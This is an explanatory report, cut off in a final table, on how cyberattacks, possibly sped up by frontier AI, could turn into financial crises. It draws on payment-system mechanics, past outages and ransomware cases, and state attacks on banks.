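# Cyberwar and market instability as possible outcomes of transformative AI in finance

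## How a cyberattack could become a financial crisis

A cyberattack on a bank, payment system or stock exchange can steal money, expose customers' data or stop the firm from working. Financial firms suffer nearly one-fifth of all cyber incidents, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In a financial crisis, so many institutions or markets fail together that households and companies can no longer pay, borrow or sell in the ordinary way. Economists call the danger of such a breakdown systemic risk. No cyberattack has yet caused a financial crisis, and whether attackers with advanced AI could cause one depends on a chain of events that nobody has seen happen in full.

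### One payment and one share trade

Suppose a builder in Ohio owes a timber merchant in Oregon $200,000 and tells her bank to pay. The bank checks her balance, subtracts the sum and sends a message through a payment network. The network confirms that the merchant's bank is a member and passes the message on, and the merchant's bank accepts it. These steps are called clearing. The banks have exchanged and checked information, but no money has moved between them. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Unpacking clearing and settlement* explains that, at this point, the builder's bank owes the merchant's bank and the merchant's bank owes the merchant.

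Settlement pays off the debt between the banks. In the United States, banks can settle through their accounts at the Federal Reserve, the central bank, which subtracts $200,000 from one account and adds it to the other. This is why the Fed is nicknamed "the bank for banks", a phrase that the Atlanta Fed's *Understanding the Fed* (2026) also uses. The Fed's service for large payments, Fedwire Funds, settles more than $4.7 trillion on an average day, according to Business Wire.

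Fedwire settles each payment individually and in full, so banks need liquidity (cash or assets they can quickly turn into cash) throughout the day. They rely on incoming payments for some of it. Other networks add up what each bank owes and is owed, and settle only the difference at set times. This netting reduces the cash banks need, but until settlement the banks are in effect lending to one another, and if one defaults, the others take a loss.

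An attacker can break the sequence at the builder's bank, in the network or at the central bank. If the builder's bank can receive payments but not send them, money accumulates there, and the banks waiting for it may run short and hold back their own payments. If the network stops, all its members have to find another route at the same time. A failure at the central bank is the worst of the three because most of the other routes also go through it.

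Share trades take more steps to settle. When broker A sells 1,000 shares to broker B on an exchange, the exchange sends the details to a clearing house, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC). NSCC checks the trade and guarantees it, so if either broker goes bust before the shares and the money change hands, NSCC completes the trade. It also offsets what each broker owes against what it is due, which is called netting. On an average day in 2020, netting cut $1.77 trillion of trading to just under $38 billion of final settlement, according to DTCC, which owns NSCC. A sister company, the Depository Trust Company, records who owns what and moves the shares to broker B's account. Since May 2024, trades have normally settled one business day after they are made, according to the training site IB Interview Questions.

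If the exchange goes down, traders can no longer see current prices, and neither can the lenders and funds that use those prices to value their holdings. If the clearing house goes down, firms lose both its guarantee and its netting, and without netting they would have to move about 47 times as much money to settle the same trades, based on the 2020 figures. If the depository's records are in doubt, buyers cannot prove they own their shares, which makes the shares hard to sell or borrow against. US government bonds move through a separate Fed service, Fedwire Securities, which carried about $2.6 trillion a day in 2025, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Fedwire® Securities Service* (2026). Regulators call all these shared systems financial market infrastructure.

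### Exposed, stopped and falsified records

Security specialists sort attacks by what they do to data. A confidentiality attack exposes private information, such as customers' account details. An availability attack stops a system from working, for instance by flooding it with traffic or scrambling its files. An integrity attack alters data, such as balances or payment instructions, so that nobody can trust the records.

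Corrupted data is harder to recover from than a system outage. If a bank's computers halt at 11:00, the staff know what every account held at 10:59, so they can restart from there and work through the queue. But if an intruder has been changing balances for three weeks, the staff must find out when the changes began and which entries are false, and the nightly backups may have copied the false ones. By then, customers have spent money and other banks have settled payments based on those balances, so if one bank restores an old copy, its records will no longer match everyone else's. Brando, Kotidis and colleagues (2022), in *Implications of Cyber Risk for Financial Stability*, cite this need for data to be consistent within and across firms as a reason such incidents are hard to remedy.

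Firms recovering from a cyberattack also face a trade-off between speed and accuracy. *Cybersecurity and Financial Stability* (2017), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, explains that a firm that recovers quickly has had less time to make sure that the recovered data are correct and free of the infection. Official targets favour speed. International standards give market infrastructure two hours to resume work, a figure that goes back to US guidance written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ros (2020), in *The making of a cyber crash*, objects that time targets are easy to convey but draw attention away from corrupted data.

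If depositors believe that a bank has permanently lost its record of their balances, that belief may do as much harm as an actual loss. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, says the belief alone could cause a shock severe enough to threaten the whole system, as quoted in Finextra's *ESRB warns cyber threats pose systemic risk*.

### The chain from intrusion to crisis

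To end in a crisis, an attack has to get through five links:

1. An attacker gets in.
2. The damage reaches a system that is hard to replace or that many firms share.
3. Payments or prices fail.
4. People and trading programs react.
5. The backstops hold or fail.

Ordinary defences stop most attempted attacks at the first step. Attackers get in with stolen passwords, through a supplier, or through a software flaw. Developers repair flaws with software changes called patches. A zero-day is a flaw that the developers don't know about, or that attackers use before a patch exists, so even a bank that installs patches promptly is vulnerable to it.

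Once inside, an attacker can do system-wide harm in two ways. One is to hit a service that has no substitute. A bank's customers can eventually move to another bank, but there is no second depository with a copy of who owns which shares. The other is to exploit software that many firms share. Brando and colleagues describe two patterns of damage. In the "domino effect", one firm's trouble passes to the next, for example through missed payments. In the "popcorn effect", many firms fail at about the same time because they all installed the same infected update, even if they owe each other nothing. A backup system that runs the same software may fail too. The danger that many firms fail together through a shared supplier or program is called concentration risk.

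Payments or pricing then fail, and the harm depends a good deal on when this happens. A two-hour outage on a Sunday is a nuisance, but the same outage late on a busy weekday leaves banks short of money they have promised to others. Longer operating hours and faster settlement have removed many of the pauses in which technicians used to make repairs.

Whether a cyberattack becomes a financial crisis depends on the reaction to it. Ros concludes that operational trouble can spread widely by itself but, based on the evidence available in 2020, a systemic event also requires a loss of confidence, a financial squeeze, or both.

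Confidence matters because a bank lends out or invests most of what its customers deposit and cannot repay them all at once. A run is a rush to withdraw before the money is gone, and a cyber run is one set off by a cyberattack or the fear of one. If the attack disables a bank's payment system, its customers may be unable to withdraw, which slows the run there. But customers of healthy banks, afraid of being locked out next, may rush to take their money out. Economists use formal models of runs to work out when it becomes sensible to join the rush.

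A bank that has not received the payments it expected runs short of cash and tries to borrow. If other banks are hoarding cash, it sells assets instead. In a liquid market, where people can trade without moving the price much, the sale does little harm. But when many firms sell at once, the price drops, everyone who holds the same assets takes a loss, and some of them have to sell as well.

Several backstops could limit the damage. Central banks lend to institutions that are short of cash. Circuit breakers halt trading after a price moves by a set amount, which gives traders time to think. Firms keep spare systems and protected copies of their data, and authorities try to calm the public. But capital and liquidity, which regulators built up against ordinary crises, are an imperfect fit for this one. Brando and colleagues stress that they help a bank absorb losses but may do little to restore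 its systems or data. A central bank loan lets a solvent bank pay its debts, but it is not much use if the bank has lost its records of whom it owes.

### Thieves, spies and states at war

Cyberwar means attacks on computer systems by or for a state, meant to damage or coerce another state. People often use the word for anything a foreign hacker does, but the attacker's aim matters a great deal here. A thief wants the payment system to keep working, at least until the stolen money has passed through it, and a spy wants to go unnoticed. Only an attacker who means to do damage gains from the failure of the system itself, and such an attacker can wait until markets are already in trouble. An attack at such a moment is called a double coincidence, even though the attacker may have chosen the timing. An accident, such as a faulty update, can stop payments as thoroughly as sabotage can.

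The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes three hypothetical scenarios. In the first, criminals attack smaller banks and crypto firms for money. In the second, intelligence services gain lasting, hidden access to large banks and central banks. In the third, a hostile state attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems while flooding the public with false information. Only the third scenario ends in severe damage to the whole financial system. The ESRB does not assign probabilities to the scenarios. The categories also overlap, since criminals who lock a bank's files for ransom stop it from working, and a saboteur could use access that a spy has held for a year.

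### What AI might change

Transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, does not exist yet. Today's most capable general-purpose models are called frontier models, and agents built on them pursue goals and use tools with little supervision. *Financial Stability Challenges in the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2025) distinguishes such agents from artificial general intelligence, which would perform essentially all economically valuable cognitive tasks, and from a "take-off", in which better AI systems train still better ones. Nearly all the evidence about attacks concerns frontier models, so any claim about transformative AI is an extrapolation from that evidence.

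AI's clearest effect is to make it easier for attackers to break into systems. Finding a serious flaw in well-tested software used to take scarce specialists a long time, and frontier models can now do some of that work by themselves. They also help attackers exploit flaws that have already been patched. A patch shows which code was faulty, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions, work out the flaw and attack firms that have not yet installed the patch. The measure to watch is time to exploit, the gap between a flaw's public disclosure and its first confirmed use in an attack. The ESRB describes the time defenders have as falling from weeks to hours.

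Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, but repairs can be slow. A bank has to test a patch before applying it to the system that holds customers' accounts, some of its software is decades old, and some belongs to suppliers who work at their own pace. Attackers lose very little if they break something while experimenting. For these reasons, the ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage at first and defenders to catch up later.

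Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that the main worry is the scale of attacks, more than new types of attack. If many banks run the same program, an attacker with AI can find a flaw in it and use it against many of them within a short time. Banks can limit the damage by dividing their networks into sealed compartments, and AI can detect an intruder's unusual behaviour and help isolate infected machines. AI may also cause payments to fail without an attack, because a bank that rushes to patch its systems is more likely to break them.

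AI's effect on how people and markets react to an attack is harder to predict. Fake voices, images and news reports could start a run or worsen one already under way. Trading programs already respond to prices and headlines faster than people can. Korinek expects AI agents to be even faster and more opaque, and predicts that they will cause the next crash. This forecast appears in lecture slides, without supporting data. Agents that all interpreted a false headline the same way would sell together, but agents that recognised it as false could steady the price by buying.

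AI's effect on the backstops is the least obvious. It can help staff sort alarms and decide which systems to restore first. Officials would presumably still decide whether to lend to a bank or close a market, and a fast attack may not leave them enough time to find out what has happened. Transformative AI could also strain the backstops by disrupting the economy. Korinek lists lost jobs, surging interest rates and defaults by households, firms and governments among the possible results of a take-off. An attack during such a disruption would hit a financial system that was already weakened.

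### Which evidence bears on which link

Tests of AI systems on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, and reports of AI-assisted attacks on real firms provide evidence about whether an attacker gets in. The record of what states have done to each other's banks provides evidence about how far a determined attacker reaches and whether states want to cause a crisis. Past outages provide the best evidence about failures of payments and prices. Accidental outages are as useful as attacks for this purpose, except that an accident does not adapt when the defenders respond.

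Economic models and surveys of depositors provide evidence about bank runs. Market experiments provide evidence about trading programs, as do past flash crashes, in which prices fall very fast and largely recover within minutes or hours. Simulations and stress tests trace how a shock spreads from one bank to the next and check whether the backstops work, but only under conditions their designers chose. Expert judgement is the only kind of evidence that covers all five links, but experts must base it on the same scattered material.

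The steps from a cyberattack to a financial crisis are not independent, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were. A state that can get into a clearing house can probably also choose when to attack, spread false news and target the backups.

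## What past outages and criminal attacks did to payments and markets

No one has reported that AI played a part in the disruptions described here, but they show what happens when payments or prices fail, whatever the cause.

### An attack on a supplier to more than 50 banks

The best-measured case is an attack on a technology company that supplied more than 50 US banks and other lenders with core services, including their connection to Fedwire. Kotidis and Schreft (*The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, 2023) studied it using confidential Federal Reserve records of individual payments. They withhold the company's name, the dates, the exact length of the outage and the type of attack. When the company discovered the intrusion, it took its systems offline to limit the damage. For several days, its customers could receive Fedwire payments but could not send them in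 the usual way.

Economists call this a natural experiment because events, rather than a researcher, determined which banks lost their connection. Payments also rise and fall for other reasons, such as the dates on which government bonds settle, so Kotidis and Schreft used a method called difference-in-differences. For each pair of sending and receiving banks, they calculated how payments had changed since the same weekday a week earlier. They then compared the changes for the company's customers with those for other banks paying the same recipient on the same day.

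Suppose a bank normally receives 100 payments from one of the company's customers and 100 from an unaffected bank. On the day of the attack, it receives 60 from the customer and 90 from the unaffected bank. The unaffected bank's payments fell by a tenth, so without the attack the customer would probably have sent about 90 too. It sent 60, so the estimated effect of the attack is a one-third drop in the customer's payments.

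On the first day, the company's customers sent an estimated 33% fewer payments than the comparison banks, and the value of their payments was 46% lower. The value estimate is fairly imprecise. Given its standard error, the drop could be anywhere from about 32% to 57%. The drop in value shrank to 20% in the middle days and 18% on the last day. The two groups' payments did not diverge before or after the attack, which makes it hard to attribute the drop to anything else.

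The effect on the payment system as a whole was tiny. The customers normally sent 0.7% of the value that passed through Fedwire, so a 46% drop disrupted about 0.32% of it, or some $15 billion at today's volumes. This may be an underestimate, because the 46% is an average across pairs of banks and gives less weight to the heaviest senders than the raw totals do. In those totals, the value of the customers' payments fell by 72% from the week before, which would put the disruption at about 0.5% of Fedwire's value.

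The customers kept sending some payments through slower methods that Fedwire offers. Staff could enter payments on a website or phone them in, usually three to a call. They needed prior authorisation and a way to prove their identity, and many banks were slow to switch. On the first day of the attack, 74% of the customers sent at least one payment by the close, compared with the 93% that would have done so on a normal day. More than 6% sent nothing until the attack was over. Moving to a rival supplier was unrealistic because the suppliers' systems do not work together and paying for two would have cost too much.

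The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening. Kotidis and Schreft estimate that the extra time reduced the first-day drop in value from 51% to 46%. It did not raise the number of payments, because staff used the time to send the larger ones. The supplier's repairs made a bigger difference. On the last day, banks that were still cut off were sending 46% less by value, about the same drop as on the first day, and reconnecting the others reduced the total disruption by 62%. The banks still waiting may have been the ones that coped worst, in which case the comparison overstates the effect of the repairs.

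### How the shortage reached other banks

Money that the supplier's customers could not send piled up in their accounts at the Fed, where their balances rose by 16% relative to other banks'. The banks waiting for that money had less to spend. Kotidis and Schreft measured each bank's exposure as the share of its incoming payments that came from the supplier's customers in the weeks before the attack. About 60% of receiving banks had some exposure, and their average exposure was 15%. For each percentage point of exposure, a bank's incoming payments fell by 0.7% on the first day, so a bank with average exposure lost roughly a tenth of them. The drop was almost twice as large for small banks as for big ones.

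How these banks filled the gap depended on their size. Small banks, especially those with low reserves, became slightly more likely to borrow from the Fed's discount window, where solvent banks that are short of cash can borrow against collateral. Many of the larger banks borrowed overnight in the market, mostly from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of lenders set up to fund other lenders. The very largest drew down their big cash buffers.

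If these banks had then held back their own payments, a further round of shortages would have followed. Kotidis and Schreft conclude that this did not happen, but their estimates leave some doubt. The exposed banks sent significantly less during normal business hours on the first day. With evening payments included, the drop is about the same size but just short of statistical significance. There was probably a small third round, which the longer hours kept from growing.

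The study shows that the payment system absorbed the loss of some of its members, but nearly everything that helped depended on the Federal Reserve. Banks could reach Fedwire through a website and a phone line, Fedwire stayed open longer, and the Fed made emergency loans. An attack on Fedwire itself would have removed most of these remedies at once. The largest US banks were also not customers of the supplier, and ten banks send 60% of all Fedwire payments. If the attack had cut off those ten and their payments had fallen by the same 46%, more than a quarter of the money sent over Fedwire would have stopped.

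In a 2023 draft, Kotidis and Schreft found that a bank's size made no difference to how well it kept sending payments. But in the *Journal of Finance* version, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) report that large banks performed better, which would make small banks the weak point both as senders and as receivers.

### Two ransomware attacks

Ransomware scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. On 31 January 2023 the LockBit gang used it against ION, which supplies software that banks and brokers use to process trades in futures and other derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as copper or a share index). The attack affected 42 clients, and Insurance Journal (2023) reported that several European and US banks and brokers had to process some trades by hand. Firms also struggled to work out their margin, the deposit a trader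 puts up against possible losses. About a fifth of the clearing members of CME, the Chicago futures exchange, were among the victims, according to WatersTechnology's *One-fifth of CME clearing members hit by Ion hack*.

The effect on trading was modest. One London broker warned the London Metal Exchange that dealers would probably trade less while processing was so awkward, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported. Firms began to reconnect to ION on 6 February, after six days. The regulators' data took longer to recover. On 16 February the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (2023), which oversees US derivatives markets, was still postponing its weekly report on traders' positions. Lukken (2023), in *FIA's CEO Walt Lukken speaks on cyber resilience before CFTC*, credits exchanges and clearing houses with extending deadlines. His trade association also held daily calls to share advice and dispel rumours,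 and attendance grew from about 150 people to more than 700.

The second attack, on 8 November 2023, came closer to causing a serious failure. LockBit hit the New York brokerage of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC). The brokerage settled trades in US government bonds for other firms and handled repos, which are short loans secured by bonds. Bansal (2023) reports in *In the Market* that after the brokerage lost its systems, bonds from its repo trades kept arriving at BNY Mellon, the bank that settles trades in US government bonds. The brokerage could not send the cash to pay for them, so BNY Mellon was in effect lending it the money. The debt reached $9 billion, about 19 times the brokerage's $480.7 million of net capital, the money it could call on quickly.

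ICBC in China sent its brokerage enough cash to repay the debt, and BNY Mellon's staff cleared the trades one by one, using details the brokerage delivered on a USB stick. The value of US government bonds that firms failed to deliver in repo trades rose from $25.5 billion to $62.2 billion in a day, the highest since March, according to figures collected by Finadium. The Fed again kept Fedwire open late, and the repo market stayed open a couple of extra hours, or four according to American Banker.

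A US government auction of $24 billion of 30-year bonds also went unusually badly on 9 November, the day after the attack. The dealers who are obliged to bid had to take 24.7% of the bonds, against an average of 12% that year, according to a trader quoted in The DESK's *Impact of ICBC hack on trading US Treasuries*. Some traders blamed the attack, but auctions go badly for many reasons and nobody has shown that this one would have gone well without it. The brokerage took much longer to recover than the market did, and failed to keep its books up to date until 1 March 2024, almost four months after the attack, according to the regulator's findings in Banking Dive.

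### Two accidents

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. This was the "popcorn effect", in which many firms fail at once because they share a program. Because the program was a security product, the firms that had installed it were careful ones. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* lists the incident beside an outage that month at Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. The Swift outage affected large payments in Britain and other countries.

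The other accident was a hardware fault on 27 February 2025 that stopped TARGET, the euro area's counterpart to Fedwire, for most of a working day. Unlike the American supplier's customers, banks had no equivalent system to turn to, because they hold their central bank money in TARGET. Adrian and colleagues cite this outage and a 2023 technical failure in the Bank of England's settlement system as evidence that operational problems can spread to core markets. Banks could wait out the TARGET outage because it was short and, probably, because nobody had reason to think the records were wrong. An attack of the same length would have given them reason to doubt the records.

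### The number of attacks and the size of losses

The IMF's April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* found that cyberattacks across the whole economy had more than doubled since the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Blueprint's *Rising cyber threats pose serious concerns for financial stability*. Most attacks cost the victim little, but the size of extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. The credit reporting company Equifax, for example, paid more than $1 billion in penalties after intruders stole data on about 150 million people in 2017. The IMF adds that indirect costs, such as damage to a firm's reputation, are substantially higher.

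In Britain, too, the number of highly significant cyber incidents rose, by 50% in 2024–25, according to National Cyber Security Centre figures reported by CFOtech UK. In July 2026 the British finance ministry estimated potential losses for large firms at close to £466 million, according to A&O Shearman's *HMT report on cyber resilience* (2026). That is far less than the IMF's $2.5 billion, but the two figures measure different things, so the gap does not show that losses have fallen.

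Losses are also a poor guide to the danger of a financial crisis. Equifax's penalties were large, but they didn't stop any payments. ICBC's brokerage owed BNY Mellon $9 billion, but BNY Mellon held government bonds as collateral and was repaid, so the debt never became a loss. If the brokerage had defaulted that week, the harm to other firms would have depended on who was waiting for its cash, and loss totals don't show that.

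### Why none of them became a crisis

Staff at the supplier's customers, at ION's clients and at BNY Mellon did much to limit the disruption by handling some business manually. But people can process only so many trades by hand, and a bank that sends thousands of payments a day cannot replace an automatic link with a phone line that takes three payments per call. The workarounds were enough because the affected firms handled a small share of the traffic. One of Bansal's sources called ICBC's brokerage mid-sized and said that the biggest dealers in government bonds did not clear through a firm like it.

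Spare cash mattered at least as much. Banks that missed payments because of the supplier's outage could draw on reserves or borrow, and ICBC's brokerage had one of the world's largest banks behind it. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, told Bansal that other firms in its position might not have found the money and would have defaulted. He said one default could have led to others unless a clearing house stood behind the trades. According to Investment Executive, the rating agency Moody's said the attack stayed contained because the brokerage was financially strong and because the attackers used ransomware rather than other malicious software. Moody's presumably meant software that destroys data or spreads from firm to firm.

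The worst of each disruption was also over within days. Cash buffers and overtime can cover a gap of that length, but neither lasts indefinitely. Kotidis and Schreft found that, on the first day, small banks with larger reserves were less likely than other small banks to borrow from the Fed. The difference disappeared in the following days, perhaps because the banks with larger reserves had used up their spare cash.

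Calm markets helped too, though this was partly luck. Lukken told regulators that ION's clients were back to normal on 8 March 2023. Two days later, Silicon Valley Bank failed and set off the worst US banking panic since 2008. If LockBit had struck ION five weeks later, brokers would have been processing trades by hand and guessing at their margin while prices swung violently. Markets were less calm when ICBC was attacked, because investors were already worried about the market for US government bonds. But they were not panicking, and lenders were still willing to lend.

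### What the record leaves out

Five major disruptions passed without a crisis, but five cases are too few to show that the risk is low. If the five were independent and each had the same probability *p* of becoming a crisis, the probability of getting through all of them would be (1 − *p*)⁵, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 45%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, these cases alone cannot rule out that such an event becomes a crisis almost half the time. The true probability is surely lower. Thousands of smaller incidents have also passed without a crisis, but most of them never affected a system that many firms share, so they provide little evidence about what happens when such a system is disrupted.

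Survivorship bias makes the record look even more reassuring, because it includes only events that the financial system survived. People still ask whether an attack could bring the system down because none has yet done so. If one had, it would have changed the rules, the buffers and the whole debate.

Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. Kotidis and Schreft conceal the dates of the attack they studied, so outsiders cannot check whether markets were calm at the time. Official accounts can also be hard to reconcile. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, as quoted by Crane Data, wrote in 2026 that "no known operational disruptions" had previously affected the US repo market. Yet failed deliveries in that market more than doubled in a day after the attack on ICBC's brokerage. The researchers may have meant a disruption of the whole market, but readers relying on their statement would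 not know that the attack had affected it.

The biggest gap concerns the attackers' motives. LockBit wanted ransoms, and nothing suggests that it chose ICBC's brokerage because a bond auction was due the next day. There is no public sign in any of the five cases that anyone falsified balances, also attacked the backup systems, or attacked again after staff found a workaround.

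## What states have done to each other's financial systems

Governments, and groups that appear to work for them, have attacked banks to stop them from operating, whereas the criminals who attacked ION and ICBC wanted money.

### American, South Korean and Ukrainian banks

From December 2011 to mid-2013, attackers flooded the websites of American banks with junk traffic so that customers could not get through. This is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which thousands of hijacked computers send requests at once. The campaign hit 46 financial institutions with up to 140 gigabits a second, according to American Banker's *War in Iran brings cyber frontline to U.S. banks*. The attacks were sporadic until September 2012 and then came almost weekly, usually during business hours. At times, hundreds of thousands of customers could not log in, and the banks spent tens of millions of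 dollars on their defences.

A group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed responsibility for the attacks and said it was protesting against an anti-Islamic video. In 2016, US prosecutors charged seven Iranians who worked for two companies that, according to the indictment, served the Iranian government. The attribution is fairly strong because the indictment names individuals and their employers, but it has never been tested at trial. The attackers reached only the banks' public websites. Banks kept paying each other over separate systems, and depositors did not panic.

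On 20 March 2013, malicious software wiped tens of thousands of computers at three banks and three broadcasters in South Korea. The attackers delivered it by breaking into the servers that the victims used to send software updates to their own machines. Cash machines and online banking stopped. Shinhan Bank restored most services the same day, but Nonghyup took longer. The stock exchange kept trading. South Korean investigators blamed North Korea's military intelligence agency because the malware and internet addresses matched those in earlier attacks. North Korea denied responsibility.

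On 15 February 2022, nine days before Russia invaded Ukraine, a DDoS attack disrupted two of Ukraine's largest banks, PrivatBank and Oschadbank, for several hours. Some people also received text messages falsely claiming that cash machines had stopped working. This combination of sabotage and false information resembled the ESRB's hostile-state scenario on a small scale. The United States and Britain blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and US officials said they had seen GRU computers sending large amounts of traffic to Ukrainian addresses. No bank run followed, and Ukraine's central bank limited cash withdrawals on 24 February because of the invasion, not the attack.

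### Iran's banks in 2025 and 2026

On 17 June 2025, during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed to have destroyed data at Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah. Customers' cards and the bank's app stopped working and most cash machines ran out of money, according to Iranian news reports cited in The Daily Hodl's *Hackers Shut Down Bank, Then Target Crypto Exchange for $81,700,000* (2025). An attack on Bank Pasargad followed. The government confirmed both attacks and said the public's data was unharmed, but some services took days or weeks to return, according to Iran International's *Iran's banks keep failing, but no one explains why* (2026).

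Predatory Sparrow then attacked Nobitex, Iran's largest crypto exchange, which lost more than $90 million, according to *Pro-Israel group hacks Iranian crypto exchange for $90 million* (Weiss, 2025). The group sent the funds to addresses containing such long phrases that it could not have had the keys to them. A crypto address is computed from a secret key, and only someone who has the key can spend what is sent there. To get an address that contains a chosen phrase, people have to generate keys at random until one produces it. Bitcoin addresses use 58 different characters, so a 20-character phrase in a fixed position would take about 58²⁰ attempts, or roughly 10³⁵. The analytics firm Elliptic, quoted by CyberScoop, concluded that the group had in effect burned the money to send a political message.

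The attribution is weaker here than in the earlier cases. The group claimed the attacks, but no government has accepted responsibility, and Vicens reported only "possible ties to Israel" in *Iran crypto exchange hit by hackers, $90 million destroyed*. Any effect the attacks had on Iranian markets is impossible to separate from the effect of the missiles.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and hackers joined in within hours. SOCRadar's *Pro-Iran Cyberattacks on Financial Services* counts 1,583 incidents up to 6 April, of which 144 (9%) targeted financial institutions, in 14 countries. They began as DDoS attacks and became destructive in April. SOCRadar sells security services, and a count of incidents is a poor measure of the harm they did. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Cyber Attacks Hit Gulf Institutions as Regional Conflict Moves Online*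 reports that banks in the Gulf were among the targets. American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat* reports that Iran also named US banks as targets after a strike on Bank Sepah. But Dawn's *US banks on high alert for cyberattacks as Iran war escalates* reported in the first weeks of the war that the financial industry had not suffered a major disruption from a hostile attack in recent memory.

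Iran's own banks suffered much more. In mid-June 2026, an attack disrupted a communications system shared by four of them: Melli, Tejarat, Saderat and the Export Development Bank. Officials said no data had been deleted (The Jerusalem Post, *Cyberattack disrupts services at four Iranian banks, state media says*). Some card services were back within a day (Xinhua, *"Limited" cyberattack disrupts 4 Iranian banks' services*, 2026). But online banking at all four banks was still disrupted on the sixth day, and by then officials were blaming a technical fault (bne IntelliNews, *Iran's four major banks face sixth day of service hacks*, 2026).

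On 23 June, after further attacks, the state-owned company that runs much of the banks' technology suspended all card operations at three of the four, as Dawn's *Iran says card-based banking hit by cyberattack on three lenders* (2026) reports. Customers turned to banks that still worked, and the extra demand reportedly caused temporary failures there too, according to *Iran's Banking Sector Under Sustained Cyber Pressure* from NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. In the American payments study, a shortage of money spread from bank to bank, whereas in Iran customers spread the disruption by turning to other banks.

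It is unclear who was responsible. A group calling itself Black Wolves claimed the first attack, but Iranian officials did not confirm this. Iran's Cyber Command later confirmed an attack without naming anyone, according to Cyber Daily's *Islamic Republic confirms banking infrastructure cyber incident* (2026). Some analysts suspected the government of restricting accounts to stop people from moving their savings into gold and foreign currency. bne IntelliNews found no official confirmation of this, but noted that outsiders would struggle to tell such a policy from a real breakdown.

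The outages made it hard for some Iranians to buy bread or pay for a taxi, but they are a poor guide to how American or European payment systems would cope. Parts of Iran's banking infrastructure are nearly 30 years old, and a banking specialist quoted by Iran International said that the core software had never been properly modernised.

### North Korea steals instead

Since 2013, North Korea's attacks on financial institutions have mostly been thefts, which depend on the institutions continuing to work. In February 2016, hackers broke into Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and used its connection to Swift to request $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Most of the payments did not go through, but $101 million left the account, and $81 million of that reached the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos. US prosecutors later charged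 a North Korean programmer.

The theft was an integrity attack, because the hackers sent false payment instructions and tampered with the software that would have shown those instructions to the staff. They falsified only what they needed to, and they could not have been paid if they had crashed the New York Fed's systems.

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. CrowdStrike (2026) describes a $1.46 billion theft that year as the largest financial theft ever reported, and says the thieves got in through tampered software from a supplier. It puts North Korea's total for 2025 at $2.02 billion, 51% more than the year before, with that one theft making up almost three-quarters of it.

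Bybit's customers then withdrew billions of dollars more. The exchange survived by borrowing from other crypto firms and paying everyone who asked. The thieves had no use for a run on the exchange but nearly caused one, so an attack can do more damage than the attacker intends.

### Why states might hold back

No state is publicly known to have brought down the main settlement system of a large economy. One explanation is that states depend on the same financial system as their enemies. China, for example, owns hundreds of billions of dollars of US government bonds, and destroying the records of who owns them would put its own savings in doubt. States may also fear retaliation, by cyberattack or other means. And they may doubt that they can confine the damage, since the banks under attack owe money to banks in neutral and friendly countries.

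This last concern seems to have stopped at least one attack. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States considered hacking into the banking system to freeze Saddam Hussein's accounts. According to a 2009 New York Times report, officials dropped the plan because they feared the disruption would spread through the Middle East to Europe and the United States. Iraq could not have retaliated in kind, so fear of retaliation was probably not the main reason.

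Usually, though, a state that is holding back looks the same as one that can't do more damage. The attackers who flooded American banks' websites may have meant it as a warning, or the websites may have been all they could reach.

Sanctions offer a way to test the argument that shared dependence on the financial system restrains states from attacking it. A state that cannot use the international financial system has less reason to protect it, and Iran and North Korea, two of the most isolated countries, have attacked foreign banks. Iran's campaign against American banks intensified in 2012, the year Swift disconnected many Iranian banks, although the attackers gave a different reason. Russia fits the argument less well. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its reserves in 2022 and cut several of its biggest banks off from Swift, but Russia is not publicly known to have stopped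 a major Western payment system in return. It still sells oil abroad and has to collect the money, and it may also fear NATO or lack the means to attack. If shared dependence does restrain states, each new round of sanctions removes some of the target's reason to hold back.

The attacks on Iran's banks fit more easily with the argument that states hold back when an attack could damage their own economies. Iran is so isolated financially that an outage at Bank Sepah does almost no harm to banks in Tel Aviv or New York. A state can therefore stop payments in Tehran with little risk to its own economy, even if it would be afraid to do the same in London. Restraint depends on how well connected both the attacker and the victim are.

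War also changes what a state is willing to risk. By mid-March 2026, Iran had hit data centres, hotels, airports and seaports in neighbouring countries and was threatening banks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran wages economic war in hopes of outlasting U.S. and Israel* (2026). US banks had no major disruption in those weeks. Given Iran's attacks elsewhere, this was probably due to good defences or a lack of skill rather than Iranian concern for the financial system.

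### Groups that governments can disown

A state can also reduce the risk of retaliation by acting through a company or a group of supposed volunteers, because the victim may then take a long time to decide whom to punish.

| Attack | Accused | Time from first attack to formal accusation |
|---|---|---|
| US banks, from December 2011 | Seven Iranians said to be working for their government | 4 years 3 months |
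| South Korean banks, March 2013 | North Korea | 3 weeks |
| Bangladesh Bank, February 2016 | A North Korean programmer | 2 years 7 months |
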